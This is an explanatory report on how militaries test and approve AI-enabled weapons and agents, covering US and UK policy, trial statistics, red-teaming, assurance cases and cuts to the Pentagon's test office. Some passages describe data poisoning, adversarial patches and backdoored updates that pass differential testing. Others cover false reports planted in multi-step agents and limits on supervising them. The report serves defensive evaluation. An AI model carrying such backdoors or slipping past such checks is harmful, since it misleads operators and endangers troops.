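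## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field a system

Someone has to decide whether test results are good enough to put a jammer or a drone into service, and that person is usually not a tester. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from the earlier work of testers, who produce data, and evaluators, who judge the data against set criteria. The decision-maker also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, so a commander may accept a system with a poor test report because the troops have nothing better.

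### The US manual on testing AI

In the US Defense Department, an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a weapons programme moves to its next stage. The 2024 manual on operational tests of AI, DoDM 5000.101, assigns the work that precedes this decision. The programme manager gives the testers the developers' training data and the model's technical specifications. An operational test agency, usually part of one of the armed services, plans and runs the tests. A trusted agent helps the agency maintain the test data that developers never see. For systems on its oversight list, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, must approve any departure from these procedures.

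The Department of Defense makes attacks optional when testing the model by itself, but requires them when testing whether the complete system can survive. The system tests must cover data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying an AI system to get information out of it. Evaluators also have to consider how compression affects the model, which could expose the faults described earlier that appear only in the compressed version.

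Testers have to define what makes a test adequate. They might measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or check whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in real operations. For example, a test set could include trucks in snow and trucks under nets but no netted trucks in snow, which an enemy would have in winter.

The manual contains no minimum number of runs and no maximum failure rate, so each programme sets its own according to the risk. That makes sense, because a wrong label on a map does less harm than a wrong missile launch. But it also lets a programme under pressure choose a test it is likely to pass. DOT&E can refuse to approve a weak plan, though only for systems on its list.

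The manual dates from December 2024 and was apparently still in force in late 2026. Its parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), was still listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* in mid-2026, and the Department of War relied on it in its July 2026 rules for testing cyber weapons. More detailed methods may follow, because President Trump gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Some of these may stay classified.

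### Which weapons need a senior review

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) applies specifically to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Developers have to show that either kind works as expected against an adaptive enemy who takes realistic countermeasures. In effect, this requires adversarial testing, though the directive does not specify which attacks on the AI to try.

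With some exemptions, an autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of War explains that this is in addition to the tests and reviews that every weapon goes through.

Several of the autonomous defences described earlier would not need the senior review. An adaptive jammer that only disrupts equipment is exempt because its effect is neither lethal nor kinetic. A counter-drone system is exempt if an operator supervises it and it protects a staffed base from sudden or mass attack. Software that defends networks is outside the directive. For these systems, the ordinary test rules are the main safeguard. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in an urgent case, and Congress passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according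 to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

A weapon can change category without any change to its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though forces reportedly have an operator approve each strike. If a commander stopped requiring that approval, the drone would immediately become an autonomous weapon. Earlier test results would not cover the new mode, because the operator may have been catching the software's mistakes.

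An enemy's movements can make it unclear which targets a swarm may attack. Suppose an operator sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Scattering is an obvious tactic, so testers should include it in their scenarios.

Trump's memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. No update seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive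 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition, and it allows weapons that select their own targets.

### Britain and NATO

Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Since 2022, British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither that phrase nor the American one gives testers a figure for how many seconds an operator needs or how many alarms one person can handle.

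Britain's general rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They cover AI used in offices as well as weapons, from planning to retirement. Each major defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for AI, and higher risks require more senior approval. The British rules make it clear who is responsible for a decision, but the American manual contains more detail on test data and kinds of attack.

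Each NATO country decides for itself whether to field a system, because NATO does not approve its members' weapons. In their revised AI strategy of July 2024, the allies planned a shared network for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Such a network could spare a small country from building its own test ranges. But an ally that relied on another's results would need to know which attacks the testers had tried, and governments tend to classify that information.

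### What failure-free trials show

Suppose a counter-drone system completes 60 test runs without a failure. To see what this proves, let p be the true chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

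(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 60, the bound is 4.9%, so 60 runs without a failure are compatible with a system that fails almost once in 20 attempts.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3/n. If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

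Good systems will also often fail these tests. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed maximum, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Its developers would be tempted to make a small change and start again. But a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A test report should therefore include every attempt.

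Runs that resemble one another provide less evidence. If the 60 runs took place on six days, and each day's weather decided the result of all ten runs that day, the team has effectively done six trials. The upper bound is then 39%.

### An enemy who searches for the weak case

Even 299 independent runs provide little protection against an intelligent enemy. Divide the possible missions into conditions, such as combinations of terrain, weather and enemy tactics. Let qᵢ be the share of missions that take place in condition i and fᵢ the chance of failure there. Random trials estimate the average,

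Σ qᵢ fᵢ,

but an enemy who can choose the condition will look for the largest fᵢ. A low average does not limit it.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common conditions and the system always fails in one of them. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 299 random test runs in a row. An enemy who finds the bad condition can make the system fail every time. With a stolen copy of the model, the enemy could search for that condition in a simulator without risking any drones.

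Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find a rare bad condition. If the condition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each trial, the testers would need 2,995 trials to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If the chance were one in a million, they would need about three million. A red team does better because it searches as the enemy would, using each result to choose the next attempt.

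A red team's failure to find anything is harder to quantify. Suppose experts see an even chance that the system has a serious weakness, and that a red-team campaign would find it 70% of the time. After three independent campaigns without a discovery, the chance of a weakness falls from 50% to 2.6%. But if half of such weaknesses are of a kind that the team's tools cannot find, and the 70% applies only to the rest, the chance falls only to 34%, and a fourth campaign with the same tools barely lowers it. A second team with different tools would add more evidence.

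Red-teaming also has to continue after fielding, because attackers improve. If a detector withstands an adversarial patch this year, a commander can infer little about whether it will withstand the patches attackers use in 2028.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured way to connect test results with the decision to field a system. Richard and colleagues describe its parts as claims about what must hold, evidence about the system, and an argument for why test evidence applies in the field. The argument often gets the least attention. A team may have a clear claim and hundreds of clean runs but no good reason to think that the test range resembles the battlefield.

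The table gives an invented example for the reconnaissance drone described at the start. The last column lists events after which the commander should no longer rely on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes | The claim expires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds 90% of uncovered trucks in daylight | Flights at three ranges | The ranges resemble the area of operations | The unit moves to different terrain |
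| It still finds 80% if the trucks carry adversarial patches and the enemy has no copy of the model | Red-team flights with patches computed on substitute models | The enemy's substitute is no better than the red team's | The enemy captures a drone or steals the weights |
| It refuses to load an altered model | Attempts to load altered files | The key that signs the files is secret | The key leaks or the loading software changes |

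A single statement that the drone is "robust" would hide these limits. The second claim is narrower, but a commander who loses a drone over enemy territory can see immediately that the claim no longer holds. Someone must also be responsible for acting on that. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and an assigned owner for any uncertainty that remains after testing.

An assurance case can become a formality, because its writers usually want approval and so tend to collect evidence that supports their claims. An independent reviewer should look for weaknesses in the argument as a red team does in the drone, for instance by asking what the enemy would do if one of the assumptions were false.

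### Retesting after updates

Good test results apply only to the version tested. Under the US manual, each programme needs a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again after fielding. New sensors, new data and changes in the threat can all be reasons to re-evaluate a system. Changes in the threat matter most for adversarial attacks, because a new enemy tactic can make old results worthless even if the software has not changed. Testers must also help detect drift in the data and support ways to return to an earlier version when performance falls.

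Repeating every test after an update is often impossible. At ten flights a day, 299 flights take a month, so a team with monthly updates would finish testing each version just as the next one arrived. Differential testing, which the manual lists among its methods, reduces the work. Testers give the old and new models the same inputs and examine the cases where their answers differ. If the models disagree on 120 of 10,000 recorded scenes, staff can review those 120 and use their flights to test the kinds of scene where the answers changed.

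The method can miss a backdoored update, because the update gives the same answers as the old model until the trigger appears. Testers therefore still need to check where the update came from, inspect the model itself and have a red team attack it.

### AI agents in military command

Agents based on language models are even harder to evaluate with these methods. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and ask what such testing could establish. DoDM 5000.101 is of limited help because it excludes generative AI.

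Their August 2026 paper reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. It is a study of methods, and the team did not test Agent Network itself. The assumptions fall into four groups:

- **Specifiability.** Testers assume they can describe the system's possible inputs and behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest. An agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works.
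- **Stability.** Testers assume that the system they tested is the one in use. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week without an update.
- **Composability.** Testers assume that results for the parts say something about the whole. Two agents can each give a valid answer and still produce plans that conflict.
- **Supervisability.** Testers assume that an operator can follow what the system does and step in. Agents that delegate to other agents leave the operator less time and less understanding.

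Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error only 61% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. In practice, errors are not independent because each output becomes the next input, so a false report that an enemy plants at step three can affect every later step. Testers who check only the final answer would miss an agent that reached the right conclusion from the wrong source.

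Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think narrower claims are possible where the methods are mature. A team could claim that an agent works within a defined set of missions, that both its answer and the sequence of steps behind it were correct, that software blocks certain actions, or that its results vary by a known amount when it repeats a task. Some of the evidence can come only from use, so the authority has to keep reconsidering the decision to field the system.

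A commander might, for example, allow an agent to summarise reports from listed databases but not to rank targets. If the agent's summaries start to differ from those of the tested version, the permission lapses until someone investigates.

The paper identifies supervisability as a problem but does not assess how to prove that people can supervise a system, because that requires experiments with people. This leaves a large gap, since the Pentagon's public assurances rely heavily on human operators. An officer who approves 200 recommendations a day may not really be supervising. Testers could measure this by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and counting how many the officer rejects.

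The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Fewer people to check the evidence

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, so that someone independent of the programmes would judge their tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

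GAO figures cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) show that authorised civilian posts at the testing office fell from 126 to 30, while its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The ratio rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The cuts also removed senior civilians whose rank had put the testing office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

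DOT&E was already overseeing few of the programmes on the fast-track route for fielding weapons. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Military Times (2026), which carried the same story, reports that the route lies outside the office's formal mandate. DOT&E also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should add the fast-track programmes to the mandate.

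For AI, lost expertise may matter more than the number of posts. An official judging a drone's assurance case has to recognise that an adversarial patch computed on a poor substitute model is a weak test. An overloaded official from another field might see only that the drone passed. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

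Even with more staff, some tests would still be inadequate because of the shortages of modern jammers and validated threat models described earlier. An official deciding whether to field a system needs to know which cyber and spectrum threats were missing from its tests, because a system can have a clean record without having faced them.

### The dispute over speed

Advocates of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. Hegseth justified the cuts to the Pentagon's test office by saying that redundant work there was affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly (NavyCRF, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone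 pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent guidance meant to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Pressure to field systems will probably increase. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The near-term milestones Vincent lists cover guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

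There are good reasons to field a system quickly. Troops under drone attack may be better off with a system that works 70% of the time than with nothing. An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks can make a year-long test irrelevant before it ends, and some weaknesses appear only in combat.

Critics answer that an untested system may fail when an enemy attacks it. In a letter about the new directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded autonomous weapon into causing an accident if the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country as a result. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight criticises the cuts to the test office in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The Army's new rifle was among the programmes dropped from the oversight list.

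A rough calculation illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose a counter-drone system would stop ten more drones a month, so delaying it for a three-month test would let 30 through. Suppose also that the system has a 25% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and that the test would find such a flaw 60% of the time. The test then has a 15% chance of preventing the harm from the flaw. The test is worthwhile if the flaw would let through more than 30/0.15 = 200 extra drones.

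That much harm is unlikely at a single base. But if 100 bases run the same model, an enemy who discovers the flaw at one can use it at all of them, and two extra drones per base would be enough to cause it. The case for fielding quickly is therefore stronger for a small, varied set of systems than for one model that the whole force depends on.

Better testing could also reduce the delay. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO linked the department's slow weapons development partly to testing problems. Air Force officials working on a training jet, for example, had trouble getting data on time and transferring large files under cybersecurity rules. GAO recommended involving testers in programmes from the start, testing in repeated cycles and getting continuous feedback from users. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations,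 partly accepted five and rejected one.

Commanders can also field a system in stages. They might install it at five bases while the red team continues its work, keep the old defences running beside it, and expand only if it holds up. The troops at those bases get help sooner, and a hidden flaw endangers five sites instead of 100. But the enemy also gets an early look at the system, and if it finds an attack that works, it might wait to use it until every base has the system.
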